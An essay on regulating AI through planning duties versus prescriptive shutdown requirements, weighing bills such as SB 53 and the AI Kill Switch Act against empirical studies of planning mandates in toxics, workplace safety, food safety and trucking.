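The case for planning duties in AI goes back to a 2003 article in which Coglianese and Lazer worked out which industries such duties suit and when a firm will act on what it finds. They had meat and chemical plants in mind, so it is unclear how well their conditions fit AI.

### Conditions for each kind of rule

Coglianese and Lazer begin with how hard it is for regulators to get information. If officials could learn everything without effort, they could specify the ideal equipment for each firm, measure every result or judge every plan correctly, so the kind of rule would not matter. In practice, they usually know less than the firm does about how its operations cause harm, so they should choose the rule that depends on information they can get easily.

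Two features of an industry determine which kind of rule suits it. One is how cheaply officials can measure the harm, or something that tracks it closely. If they can measure a smokestack's emissions, they can set a limit and let each firm find the cheapest way to meet it. The other is how similar the firms are and how stable their technology is. If the firms all use much the same process and will still be using it in ten years, officials can identify one good device and require it everywhere.

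| | Firms similar and stable | Firms varied or changing |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm cheap to measure** | Prescriptive or performance-based rule | Performance-based rule |
| **Harm costly to measure** | Prescriptive rule | Management-based rule |

Food safety belongs in the bottom right cell. Meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the laboratory results come back, so officials can't rely on testing the product. They also can't design one process for every firm. The US Food and Drug Administration observed that even among juice makers, no two had the same source of ingredients, the same technique or identical facilities.

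The argument for requiring firms to plan in the hard cases is largely that the alternatives fail there, which does not show that planning succeeds. Coglianese and Lazer accept this, and say the potential benefits depend on whether officials can get firms to take the public's interest seriously when they plan. They also acknowledge that good management might do better than the available equipment even in an industry of similar firms.

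They note in a footnote especially relevant to AI that regulators can apply the same test to one part of a problem at a time. An industry may be far too varied for a standard process and still contain one step that every firm performs in much the same way.

### How planning works and where it stops

Planning duties could improve safety partly by making firms look for problems. A firm will not pay for a study unless it expects the study to earn back its cost. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of a study with a 10 percent chance of finding a change that saves the firm $1 million, and a 90 percent chance of finding nothing useful. The study is worth $100,000 on average, so if it costs $150,000 the firm will not do it, even though one firm in ten would have found a change it wanted to make. A planning duty forces all ten to look. It may also help where managers have never thought about a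 hazard, as with the faulty sensor at Northfork.

Planning also draws on knowledge that officials lack. Northfork's operators know which substation has the unreliable sensor, and an inspector who visits once a year probably doesn't. A planning duty makes the people with that knowledge responsible for the decision. Coglianese and Lazer add that managers and employees are more likely to see their own organisation's rules as reasonable, and so to follow them.

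Once a firm knows what it could do, whether it acts depends on who gains. The Massachusetts toxics law requires firms to plan but not to act, and the state was counting on them to find changes that paid for themselves. Coglianese and Lazer think that firms more often have too little reason either to study the problem or to fix it. In that case, officials have to enforce both steps.

Enforcing the second step can discourage the first. Suppose the study in the example also has a 10 percent chance of finding a measure that helps only the public, and that the regulator would then force the company to spend $2 million on it. The study's average value falls from a gain of $100,000 to a loss of $100,000, before counting the cost of the study. A company that might have investigated voluntarily would now prefer not to.

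If the law requires a firm to study its hazards, the firm has a reason to leave out those that would be expensive to fix. Coglianese and Lazer point out that the hazards only the firm has the expertise to find may also be the easiest for it to hide. This is the most serious weakness in the case for planning, because planning is meant to bring out that knowledge. They propose making the planning process open enough for officials to check the data themselves, protecting whistleblowers, and punishing the falsification of records.

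### The case for planning duties in AI

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, apply the argument to foundation models, which developers train broadly so that other people can adapt them to many tasks. They compare such a model to a Swiss army knife because its uses vary, as do the problems it can cause. A restaurant might use a model to take orders, where a mistake means a customer gets the wrong soup, but a mistake could kill someone if the restaurant then lets the same model answer questions about allergens.

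Models also differ in architecture, training method and data, and small changes in any of these can alter a model's behaviour in ways its own engineers did not expect. If developers cannot foresee what a model will do, officials are unlikely to be able to prescribe in advance how to build or use one safely. Performance-based rules work better for narrow applications, such as automatic braking in a car, because an inspector can define and test good braking. Nobody has a comparable test for everything a general-purpose model might be asked to do.

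That leaves management-based rules, which Coglianese and Crum consider arguably the only kind able to cope with so much variety. A developer would have to gather information about how people use its model, look for ways it could go wrong, give users a way to report problems and revise its safeguards as it learned more. Auditors would check the work. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review might have led the company behind the self-driving car in the 2018 Arizona crash to test more at night. That is a guess about one accident, but it illustrates how they expect such reviews to change what a firm does.

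*Leashes, not guardrails* does not claim that planning is enough. Coglianese had already warned, in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, that planning can turn into routine paperwork even at firms that take it seriously at first. The paper also leaves room for targeted prescriptive rules where a risk is specific and the remedy is obvious. For instance, a rule could require chatbots to give crisis hotline details to anyone who asks how to harm themselves.

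Their argument is persuasive against rules on how to train a model or what to let it do. It is much weaker against requiring a shutdown capability, because that capability may not need to vary with how the model is used.

### Is stopping a model the same everywhere?

A hosted model runs on servers that its developer owns or rents, and customers send it requests over the internet. To stop it, the developer refuses the requests and ends the programs that answer them. The steps are much the same whether the customer is a restaurant or a power company. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover only companies that offer their systems through a hosted service or something similar, so those companies would all stop their models in much the same way. An inspector could easily measure the result by timing how long the model takes to stop answering. Under Coglianese and Lazer's test, stopping a hosted model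 therefore belongs in the top left cell of the table, where a prescriptive rule works well.

One shutdown supports this view, but only for complete stops. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), the company could not check its users' nationality at scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide. Alan Rozenshtein infers in Lawfare that the department probably relied on export-control rules, which let it impose a licence requirement on a company immediately by letter.

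Anthropic could evidently withdraw a model from everyone even though no statute required it to have that ability, so such a requirement would have changed little there. It could not make the selective cut that the government had asked for, because that depended on what it knew about its customers, and companies differ in how much they know. Selective cuts also vary greatly in difficulty, since suspending one named account is easier than excluding everyone of a certain nationality.

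The devices for stopping an AI system also vary. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials the agent needs to act. A 2024 proposal from the Center for New American Security, a think tank, would instead build the control into AI chips, which would not run without a valid authorization. A rule that required a company to be able to stop a model within a set time could accept both designs, while a rule that specified one would exclude the other.

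Firms differ most in what they must do after the model is stopped. Northfork needs people who can run forty substations by hand, while a clinic that uses the same model to summarize notes can go back to typing them. No official could write one fallback procedure for both, so Coglianese and Crum's argument applies fully here.

A single rule for a full stop therefore looks feasible for hosted models, but a selective stop might need a performance standard that allows different designs. The fallback needs a planning duty that covers the deployer as well as the developer.

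### What makes a safeguard worth carrying out

Whichever rule applies, a firm still has to decide whether to comply. A firm that cares only about money will carry out a safeguard if

*private benefit + (chance of a penalty × size of the penalty) ≥ cost*

The private benefit is what the firm itself gains, such as fewer outages. The chance of a penalty is the chance that officials both discover the safeguard is missing and punish the firm for it. This rearranges the second decision in Coglianese and Lazer's model, in which a firm that has finished planning compares the net payoff from carrying out its plan with the expected penalty for ignoring it.

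A hypothetical developer is deciding whether to build and regularly test a system for shutting off selected users. The system costs $6 million a year and saves the company $2 million a year by shortening outages. The remaining $4 million pays for other people's safety, so the company will spend it only if the expected penalty for not doing so is at least that large.

Suppose the company has promised this system in the safety framework it publishes under SB 53, then fails to build it. California's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025) caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act would allow up to $2 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill in the lame-duck session.

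The table adds the $2 million private benefit to the expected penalty, assuming officials impose the maximum. The company builds the system if the total is at least $6 million.

| Chance of a penalty | SB 53, one violation | Kill Switch Act, 10 days | Kill Switch Act, 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2.01 million: no | $2.2 million: no | $4 million: no |
| 5% | $2.05 million: no | $3 million: no | $12 million: yes |
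| 20% | $2.2 million: no | $6 million: yes, just | $42 million: yes |
| 100% | $3 million: no | $22 million: yes | $202 million: yes |

Under SB 53 the company does not build the system even if it is certain to be caught, because the penalty for a single violation is at most $1 million and the gap is $4 million. The California State Assembly records that amendments lowered the maximum from $10 million. At that earlier maximum, a 40 percent chance of a penalty would have been enough to close the gap. The current cap is a thousandth of the $1 billion in property damage above which the California Legislature defines a risk as catastrophic.

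The cap may still be large enough to make companies do inexpensive things, such as publishing a framework or filing a report on time. And if a court treated the missing system as 40 separate violations, a 10 percent chance of a penalty would close the gap.

SB 1047 tied its penalties to the cost of computing power, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes. For a model that took $1 billion of computing power to train, the maximum penalty for a first violation would be 10 percent, or $100 million, and a company that saw a 4 percent chance of paying it would build the system. But these penalties applied only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat. The company would therefore pay only if something went badly wrong and officials then won their case, and it could easily convince itself that the chance of this was below 4 percent.

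The daily penalty in the Kill Switch Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, may also have a gap, because the bill excuses technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days. A company that never built the system should not be able to call this a technical defect. If it succeeded, it could save $4 million a year until someone noticed, then build the system within 30 days and pay no penalty.

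Companies also fear losing business. If a public finding that the developer had broken its promises would also cost it a contract worth $50 million in profit, its total loss under SB 53 would be $51 million, and about an 8 percent chance of that loss would be enough to close the gap. Planning can also change the decision by lowering the cost. Suppose that while writing the plan, the company's engineers find they can adapt their existing account controls, which reduces the cost to $2.5 million. The gap shrinks to $500,000, and a 50 percent chance of SB 53's maximum penalty closes it. A planning duty and a modest fine can therefore work together, but only if a cheaper design exists and someone looks for it.

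### Arguments over naming a device

The incentive condition also explains one advantage of prescriptive rules: a missing device is easy to detect. Coglianese and Lazer note that occasional visits may be enough to check that a food plant has installed refrigeration equipment. To check that staff keep surfaces clean, an inspector may need to be there almost continuously, because staff might clean only while the inspector is present. A shutdown capability involves both equipment and routine. An inspector can see on one visit that Northfork's cut-off works, but not whether its operators still practise manual switching in the months between visits.

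A company also has less room to argue about a device than about a plan. If a rule requires "appropriate" procedures, the company and the inspector can disagree about what is appropriate, and Coglianese and Lazer warn that some inspectors will resolve such ambiguities in the firm's favour. It's harder to dispute that a model kept answering after someone pressed the shutdown switch. Shutdown rules can still contain vague terms, such as "promptly" in SB 1047.

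The strongest argument for a shutdown duty is that a stop can work before anyone understands the hazard. A plan covers only the failures its writers thought of. Coglianese and Crum argue against prescriptive rules because nobody can foresee everything a general-purpose model will do, but the same point supports having at least one measure that doesn't depend on foresight. Northfork's operators can disconnect an agent that is behaving strangely even if they don't know why. They must still notice in time, and disconnecting the agent doesn't undo damage it has already done.

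Prescriptive rules, however, go out of date. A required device may stop being the best one, and firms have little reason to develop a better one if they can't use it to comply. This is a serious objection to specifying a gateway or a type of chip. It is weaker against the Kill Switch Act, which lists actions that a company must be able to take and requires the Department of Homeland Security to reissue its rule every year. But one of those actions, "stop inference", assumes that the company controls the computers running the model, which could become less common.

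A switch may also reassure people too much. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum argue that a fixed barrier implies people can stop paying attention once it is in place. A long safety plan could have the same effect, so this risk is not a reason to prefer planning. Frequent drills would help with either, because a failed drill would show people that the switch or plan may not work. We cannot determine from theory how much people actually relax when they have a switch.

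A firm might do only what a rule requires. Coglianese and Lazer observe that a firm that has paid for compulsory pollution equipment may rely on it and never consider using fewer pollutants. An AI company might likewise install a required switch but neglect the monitoring that would tell it when to use it. A firm can also do the minimum under a planning rule, by writing the cheapest plan that complies. Requiring both a switch and a plan at least makes the company meet two minimums, and an outsider can easily test the switch.

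Some critics fear that the switch itself would be dangerous. An article in CyberScoop compares the Kill Switch Act to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993. Researchers found a serious flaw in it a year later. The article admits that the analogy is limited, and the differences are considerable. The Clipper Chip put the secrecy of people's messages at risk, whereas the main risk from a shutdown switch is that an attacker cuts off a service that people depend on. The bill also leaves the switch with the company and gives the government only the power to order its use. A utility such as Northfork would still face the risk of an attack, which is a reason to secure the switch well and plan for its misuse.

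Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains unclear who would use such a switch, what it would turn off and when using it would be justified. Requiring a device leaves these questions open. A company can settle them for its own decisions in a plan, as SB 1047 would have required, but a legislature has to decide when the government may step in.

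### Four predictions

These arguments lead to four predictions that evidence from other industries and from AI can confirm or contradict.

1. Planning duties will reduce harm mainly through changes that are cheap for the firm or save it money, and the gains will shrink as firms run out of such changes. The prediction is wrong if firms with a planning duty do no better than similar firms without one. It is also wrong if they keep adopting expensive safeguards when nobody enforces the plan.

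2. Where a safeguard costs a firm more than it gains, a planning duty will produce paper compliance unless an outsider checks the firm's conduct and the expected penalty covers the difference. If independent checks and larger penalties leave conduct unchanged, the incentive condition is missing something important.

3. A required device will reduce the particular kind of accident it can prevent, even at firms that did not want it, as long as someone tests that it works. It will do little about other accidents. Evidence that working devices leave their target accidents just as common would contradict this, and so would evidence that they improve safety generally.

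4. AI companies will usually be able to stop a hosted model completely. The difficulties will come from cutting off only some users, deciding when to act and keeping customers' operations running afterwards. A rule that requires only a full stop will therefore change little. If companies turn out to struggle with full stops, or their customers switch to backups without much trouble, this prediction is wrong.

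## Statistical studies of planning mandates in other industries

Researchers have tested planning requirements mostly where they could measure the harm, in pounds of toxic chemicals, worker injuries or meat contamination. Their results bear on two of the predictions above: that planning helps until firms run out of cheap changes to make, and that firms come to comply only on paper when nobody examines their conduct.

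### Toxic chemicals in fourteen states

In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted rules that made factories plan how to reduce toxic chemicals. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to see whether chemical releases changed more at plants under a planning rule than at plants in other states. Her data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public federal database to which manufacturers report each year how much of each listed chemical they release into the air, water and land.

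Plants under planning rules cut their releases by more pounds than plants without them. The extra reduction was about 30 percent, and it was no longer detectable after roughly six years. Plants under the rules were also more likely to adopt source reduction, which means avoiding waste at the start, for instance by switching to a less toxic solvent.

That is a large effect for rules that set no limit on pollution. In Massachusetts, one of the 14 states, a plant did not have to carry out its plan. The fading also fits the theory, because a plant that has to study its chemicals may find a leaking valve or a cheaper solvent, but after a few years it has made most of the changes that pay for themselves.

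Khanna and colleagues found similar fading among S&P 500 companies. According to their summary in *Environmental Behavior and Decision-Making*, a collection of research abstracts from the US Environmental Protection Agency, pollution prevention measures that a company took one year earlier lowered its current releases, but older measures had no lasting benefit. The researchers expected both the voluntary adoption of such measures and their effect to shrink unless regulators applied some pressure.

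Bennear's study is a quasi-experiment, so the two groups of states may differ in other ways. Comparing changes at each plant controls for differences that stay constant, such as a plant's size or industry, but not for other changes that might coincide with a planning law, such as a state hiring more inspectors that year.

### Less pollution or fewer reports?

A more specific doubt is that the data can show a larger fall in releases than actually occurred, because a plant has to report a chemical only if it uses more than a threshold amount. Suppose the threshold for a solvent is 10,000 pounds a year, and a plant uses 10,100 pounds and releases 2,000. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds and releases 1,960. Its releases have fallen by 40 pounds, but it no longer has to report the solvent, so the database shows a fall of 2,000.

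Bennear studied this problem in Massachusetts. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (Stavins and Miller, 2004), a progress report on the grant that funded her research, reports that up to 40 percent of the state's recorded decline in releases may have come from chemicals falling below the threshold. Ignoring the threshold could also put a plant in the wrong quarter of a pollution ranking 45 percent of the time.

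The 40 percent figure does not necessarily apply to the effect in the 14 states, because the same federal thresholds applied in every state. They would bias the comparison only if planning rules pushed more plants just below them. That could well have happened, because a plant that stops reporting a chemical may also escape the duty to plan for it. If 40 percent of the 30 percent effect did come from reporting, a real reduction of 18 percent would remain, but nobody knows the correct share. Bennear did count the chemicals each plant reported, and her main findings do not include a drop in that number. The rise in source reduction also suggests real changes, although plants reported that themselves too.

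### What else the states were doing

States that wanted less toxic waste usually combined several measures, including advice lines, plant visits by engineers, grants and fees. In *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, Bui and Kapon (2011) of Brandeis University tried to separate the effects of these measures. They followed 6,486 manufacturing plants from 1988 to 2003. Because states started their pollution prevention programmes in different years, the model could compare each plant's releases before and after its state acted while allowing for changes that affected all plants in a given year.

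Releases at the average plant were about 11 percent lower once a state had a programme, and nearly 18 percent lower for chemicals that the federal Clean Air Act did not already regulate. The effect vanished when Bui and Kapon treated each state's programme as if it had started a year earlier, which makes it less likely that they had picked up an existing trend.

The benefit was concentrated in states that started their programmes before 1990, where releases fell by 23 to 28 percent. In states that started later, Bui and Kapon found no clear effect from the state's own programme, but they found that plants released less when many others in their industry, anywhere in the country, already had access to advice or training. Plants in the late states seem to have learned from plants in the early states before their own governments acted.

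This learning also complicates Bennear's comparison. If a plant in Ohio copied a change that a plant in Massachusetts had found through planning, both would pollute less and the rule's measured effect would shrink. The effect could therefore have faded after six years partly because plants in other states adopted the same changes.

Bui and Kapon also estimated the effect of each type of programme:

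| State programme | All reported releases | Chemicals outside the Clean Air Act |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance, such as visits from engineers | No clear effect | Down about 20% |
| Educational seminars | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Grants | No clear effect in the simpler model; in a fuller one, a rise at first that became a decline within four years | No clear effect |
| Filing fees for pollution reports | Up about 22% | No clear effect |
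| Penalties for not reporting | Down about 23% | No clear effect |

Fees and penalties affected only reported releases of chemicals that regulators could easily check, and a fee is unlikely to make a plant pollute more. The 22 percent rise more likely came from fuller reporting, because filing a return with the state gave officials another look at the figures. Technical assistance worked where plants had less information to start with because nobody had yet regulated the chemicals.

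Bui and Kapon did not treat compulsory planning as a separate type, so it is missing from the table and their study cannot confirm or refute Bennear's result. Their study raises the possibility that some of the effect she measured came from help provided alongside the planning requirement. Massachusetts, for example, required its plants to plan and also gave them free technical advice.

The estimates for each programme type are also fragile. An earlier version of the study, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* (Bui, 2011), used a slightly larger sample and did not measure learning between states. It linked technical assistance to higher total releases at first in the states that started early. It also found that educational seminars had a large effect that faded, whereas the later version found no effect. The estimated overall effect of a state programme hardly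 changed between the versions, so it deserves more trust than the estimates for each type.

Even the estimate of the overall effect relies on little data from before the programmes began. The data begin in 1988, and about 61 percent of the plants were in states that had started their programmes by 1989. For the early states, Bui and Kapon had 1,692 yearly observations from before adoption and 57,409 from after it.

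Their percentages also describe the typical plant, because the model gives small and large plants equal weight. Bui noticed that average releases in pounds had not fallen in the same way in the early states, and traced this to 15 plants in the chemical and metal industries. Most plants became cleaner while a few large ones became dirtier. This seriously limits how well the result applies to AI, where a handful of developers build the most powerful models. Better planning at the typical company would do little to reduce the risk if one of those developers were the exception.

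Eleven states set a statewide target, such as halving toxic releases by a certain year, but had no penalty for missing it. Plants in these states made no significant further reductions once the deadline arrived. The plants' total releases rose in some of Bui and Kapon's estimates, which may be due to chance, given the small number of states.

### California's injury rule: having a plan and carrying it out

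California offers a better test of what officials should enforce. Since July 1991 it has required every employer to have an Injury and Illness Prevention Program. The employer must put it in writing, name the people responsible, look for hazards and correct them, investigate injuries and train staff. Employers must also follow prescriptive rules, such as those on machine guards.

Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues studied the rule in *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (2011), written for the research organisation RAND, which published the final version in 2012. They distinguished breaches of the general requirement to have an effective written programme from failures to perform a particular duty within it, such as training workers or investigating an accident. For each kind of violation, they compared inspected workplaces that were cited for it with inspected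 workplaces that were not. Their sample covered manufacturing, transport, utilities, wholesale trade and health care, but not construction or farming.

Injuries fell after inspectors cited a particular duty, but not after they cited only the general requirement. Excluding accident investigations, the injury rate was 22 percent lower in the year after a citation for a particular duty. With those investigations included, it was 26 percent lower, and 44 percent lower after a citation for poor training. For a workplace with 100 employees, the 26 percent reduction meant about one fewer injury each year.

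Inspectors cited these duties in only about 5 percent of inspections. They cited employers much more often for not having a written programme, and this was the only violation in about two-thirds of the inspections that found any violation of the rule. Senior officials at the state's workplace safety agency told Mendeloff and colleagues that inspectors often only asked whether the employer had a written programme. An employer that had one could therefore pass even if its staff were untrained.

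The document was also a poor indicator of which workplaces were dangerous. Employers cited only for lacking one had better prior injury records than employers with no violations. They tended to be small, non-union businesses that inspectors were visiting for the first time. Employers cited for failing in particular duties, especially training and accident investigation, had worse records than the rest.

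The penalty gave employers little reason even to write a plan. Insurance Journal (2012) reported a $150 fine for having no written plan. The agency inspected 8,000 to 10,000 of more than 700,000 workplaces a year, so an average workplace had about a 1.3 percent chance of inspection and, without a plan, an expected fine of about $2 a year. The agency inspected high-hazard industries more often. Nearly 20 years after the rule took effect, inspectors were finding missing programmes on first visits as often as before, but employers that had received a citation were much less likely to receive another.

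This matches the prediction about paper compliance, but the 26 percent figure may overstate the effect of citations. Injury rates vary from year to year, and a workplace is more likely to be cited after a bad year, so some improvement would follow even if the citation changed nothing. Mendeloff and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out the year of the inspection and analysing accident investigations separately, but they could not eliminate it because citations were not assigned at random.

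A second set of data, from workers' compensation reports, showed no effect from either kind of citation. Employers faced no penalty for leaving injuries out of those reports, and the data had substantial gaps. The positive result came from a federal survey that mainly covered workplaces with more than 40 employees, so it is weak evidence about the small businesses most likely to lack a programme.

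Mendeloff and colleagues also looked for a statewide effect and found none. After 1992, California's rate of fatal injuries fell by less than the rate in the rest of the country. Citations for particular duties could hardly have changed California's rate, since 5 percent of 9,000 inspections a year is 450 workplaces, or fewer than one in a thousand. But the rule applied to every employer, and if most of them had made work much safer in response, some sign of it should have appeared. Medical Xpress's *Workplace safety program can reduce injuries if aggressively enforced, study finds* (2012) quotes Mendeloff's conclusion that the effects were "real, but not very large".

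Higher fines might have helped, but Mendeloff and colleagues thought inspectors' questions mattered more. They suggested that an inspector who finds an unguarded machine should ask the manager how the safety programme had allowed it. British inspectors already do something similar with an employer's risk assessment. The question uses one hazard to test the plan, and an employer cannot answer it just by showing the written plan. However, inspectors would have to stay longer at each site, so they would visit fewer sites.

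The same method would suit Northfork. If its agent opened the wrong breaker, an inspector could ask which part of the plan should have prevented the mistake, whether anyone had followed that part, and what would change. But inspectors would need an incident or a visible fault to start from, and those are harder to find when the danger is a rare disaster.

### Do voluntary programmes show what a mandate would do?

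Supporters of safety programmes often point to firms that adopted them by choice. OSHA (2012), the federal workplace safety agency, argued from these employers' experience that a national requirement would reduce injuries, illnesses and deaths. But firms that volunteer may have better records because their managers care more about safety.

A study of pulp and paper mills in four countries shows how much managers differ. According to Coglianese and Nash, Robert Kagan and his collaborators sorted the firms into five types, from "true believers", which went beyond the law, to "environmental laggards", which resisted their basic legal duties. A mandate can make a laggard write the same plan as a true believer, but comparisons of volunteers don't show whether the laggard then behaves differently.

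Since 1994, Pennsylvania has offered firms a 5 percent discount on workers' compensation insurance if they have a certified safety committee of managers and workers. *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program* (Liu, Burns and colleagues, 2010) found that the scheme had no overall effect on injuries, and that many certified firms were not meeting its requirements. Firms that trained their committee members did improve. This matches the California finding that training, but not formal status alone, was associated with fewer injuries. In both states, however, the firms that trained people may have been the more committed ones.

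Better management also does not always improve outcomes. In another abstract in the EPA collection, Ervin and colleagues describe a survey of 1,964 workplaces in Oregon, 35 percent of which replied. Workplaces with more environmental management practices took more steps to prevent pollution, but neither the practices nor the steps had a significant effect on emissions and waste. The survey measured performance over a single year, so it could have missed slower gains.

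In a 2007 systematic review, Robson and colleagues searched eight databases for research on voluntary and compulsory workplace safety management systems and found 23 relevant articles. Thirteen met their quality standard, and they rated only one as high quality. The results were consistently favourable for both kinds of system, but the reviewers concluded that the evidence was too weak to recommend for or against them because the studies were few, differed widely and often had poor designs.

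Later research has not filled the gap. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a newer systematic review, includes a Spanish study that followed 556 companies that had adopted injury prevention plans and 633 that had not for more than three years. The reviewers rated the study as low quality despite its respectable sample size.

Norway's internal control regulation has required employers to organise and document their own health, safety and environmental work, and to correct the problems they find, since 1992. Few countries have had a compulsory system for as long. Saksvik, Nytrø and other Norwegian researchers surveyed firms during the 1990s and found that more of them set up a system over time, and that large firms were much more likely to have one than small firms.

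These surveys provide useful evidence about whether firms complied, but much weaker evidence about whether the regulation made anyone safer. The regulation applied to nearly the whole economy at once, so there was no comparison group of similar Norwegian firms that were exempt. Researchers could compare firms that had introduced the system with firms that had not, but the firms without it were breaking the law and probably differed in other ways.

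### Food safety plans that came with a limit

The food rules look like the most successful planning mandates, but they are the hardest to interpret. They require food producers to write hazard plans under a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). Coglianese and Nash list US rules based on HACCP for seafood in 1995, meat in 1996 and juice in 2001.

The meat rule took effect at the largest plants in January 1998 and at the smallest two years later. In the first year of testing at large plants, the US Department of Agriculture found salmonella on about 11 percent of chicken carcasses, compared with 20 percent in an earlier survey. Contamination of ground beef and pork also fell.

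The planning duty was only part of that rule. The department also set a maximum rate of salmonella for each kind of product, tested samples itself and required slaughterhouses to test for E. coli. A plant could meet the limits by improving its plan, washing carcasses with more antimicrobial spray or buying cleaner animals. The before-and-after figures cannot separate the effect of the planning duty from that of the limits, and they include no comparison group of plants not subject to the rule.

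In 2001 a federal appeals court weakened the limits by ruling that the department could not close a Texas beef grinder merely for failing salmonella tests, because the bacteria could have arrived in the meat the plant bought. The ruling makes the meat rule a less clear example of a plan backed by an enforceable result. Still, the department kept testing, and a plant that failed had to worry about inspectors and customers.

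The juice rule sets an even clearer performance standard. Juice makers must write a HACCP plan and, with some exceptions, treat the juice to reduce the most dangerous germ likely to be present to one hundred-thousandth of its original level. A 2008 study by Vojdani, Beuchat and Tauxe found that health officials had reported 21 outbreaks linked to fruit juice to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from 1995 to 2005. These outbreaks made 1,366 people ill. Fewer occurred after the rule took effect between 2002 and 2004, and some of the later ones involved producers that were exempt or had not complied.

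There were only about two outbreaks a year, so chance could explain much of the decline. Juice makers also had reasons besides the rule to change, since many had begun pasteurising after deadly outbreaks in the 1990s. If the rule did help, much of its effect probably came from the required reduction in germs, which a plant can hardly achieve without pasteurising its juice or using an equivalent treatment.

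For AI, the food rules support combining planning with measurable standards more than they support planning alone. An inspector can swab a carcass and compare the result with a numerical standard. A regulator could similarly require Northfork to plan how it would run without its agent and to show that its operators can take back control of the lines within five minutes. Nobody has a similar test for the risk that a general-purpose model will help someone build a weapon, although developers run evaluations that measure parts of that risk.

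### Features that went with an effect

In these studies, planning mandates worked best when they included more than a duty to write a plan. The comparison is rough because the studies covered different harms and no researcher varied one feature while holding the others constant.

The evidence most directly supports checking whether companies carry out their safety duties, not just whether they have a written plan. In California, injury rates were lower after inspectors cited employers for failing in particular duties, but not after they cited employers for lacking the written plan. An AI law could likewise have someone check whether a company ran the tests its framework describes, or whether its staff can carry out the shutdown it promises.

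The case for measurable outcomes is almost as strong. The food rules included germ counts, and in the toxics studies, penalties for failing to report worked only for chemicals that officials could verify. The Massachusetts threshold is a warning that some firms will change a number when a rule attaches duties to it. SB 53 defines a loss of control in terms of injury, so a company could have many near misses and report none of them.

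Technical assistance was associated with lower releases of lightly regulated chemicals, but that finding depended on how the researchers set up their model. It would probably apply better to companies that use AI than to those that build it, because a state engineer may know more about solvents than the owner of a small factory, but few officials know more about a frontier model than its developer. Northfork, which bought its agent from a vendor, could benefit from such assistance.

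The effect of public reporting is the hardest to judge. Every plant in the toxics studies reported to the same public database, so reporting cannot explain why some plants improved more than others. It may still have made planning more effective by showing managers how their plants compared with neighbouring ones. Bui and Kapon found earlier research divided on whether the database on its own reduced pollution.

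The table applies these features to the planning rules for AI.

| Rule | Public reporting | Technical help | Measurable outcome | Outside check of substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework and summaries of risk assessments | None | Only narrowly defined incidents | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Safety framework | None | Incidents | New state office could do it |
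| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Risk management file is not public | Supervised test schemes, known as sandboxes | Tests against measures the provider chooses | Mostly the provider itself; authorities afterwards |
| EU general-purpose AI code | Mainly reports to the AI Office | Official guidance | Model evaluations and serious incidents | AI Office, and outside evaluators in many cases |
| Montana Right to Compute Act | None | None | None | None |

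SB 53 is strongest on public reporting, where the evidence is least clear. The evidence is most direct on inspecting the substance of plans, which is SB 53's weakest area. California's November 2026 recommendations would address this weakness by making independent verification compulsory. The European code comes closest to having both measurable tests and outside checks, though signing it is voluntary. Montana's rule resembles California's requirement that workplaces have a written programme, but lacks even that requirement's $150 fine.

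The size of these effects may not carry over to AI at all. The toxics and injury studies measured frequent harms, which firms could reduce through many small repairs. Most of the AI laws aim at rare catastrophes, and the studies' only measure of the most severe outcome, deaths in California workplaces, showed no improvement. The toxics effect lasted six years, but in factories whose processes changed slowly. An AI company may replace its main model several times in that period. Planners could find new, cheap improvements with each model, or each model could make the previous year's plan wrong before the company had finished carrying it out.

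## Studies of mandated safety devices and cut-offs

No AI shutdown requirement has been in force long enough to measure its effect. But governments have required devices that record, limit or cut off dangerous activity in trucks, phones, stock trading, gas pipelines and factories. These cases provide evidence about the prediction that a required device reduces the kind of accident it can prevent, as long as someone tests it, and does little about other accidents.

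### Truck logging devices

American law limits truck drivers to 11 hours of driving between long rest breaks. Drivers used to record their hours on paper, which made cheating easy. Since December 18, 2017, nearly all semi-trucks have had to carry an electronic logging device, which records driving time automatically. The device makes violations harder to hide, but it does not stop the truck. The US Department of Transportation expected the mandate to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

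Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller tested that expectation in *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring* (2021). Many of the largest trucking companies had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them. The researchers compared smaller companies that had waited with eight of these large ones, using four million roadside inspections and all federally recorded crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. The University of Arkansas summarizes the results in *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*. After the mandate, companies with a single truck had 43 percent fewer violations of the hours rules but 26 percent more for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely. Crashes among small companies did not fall and may have risen.

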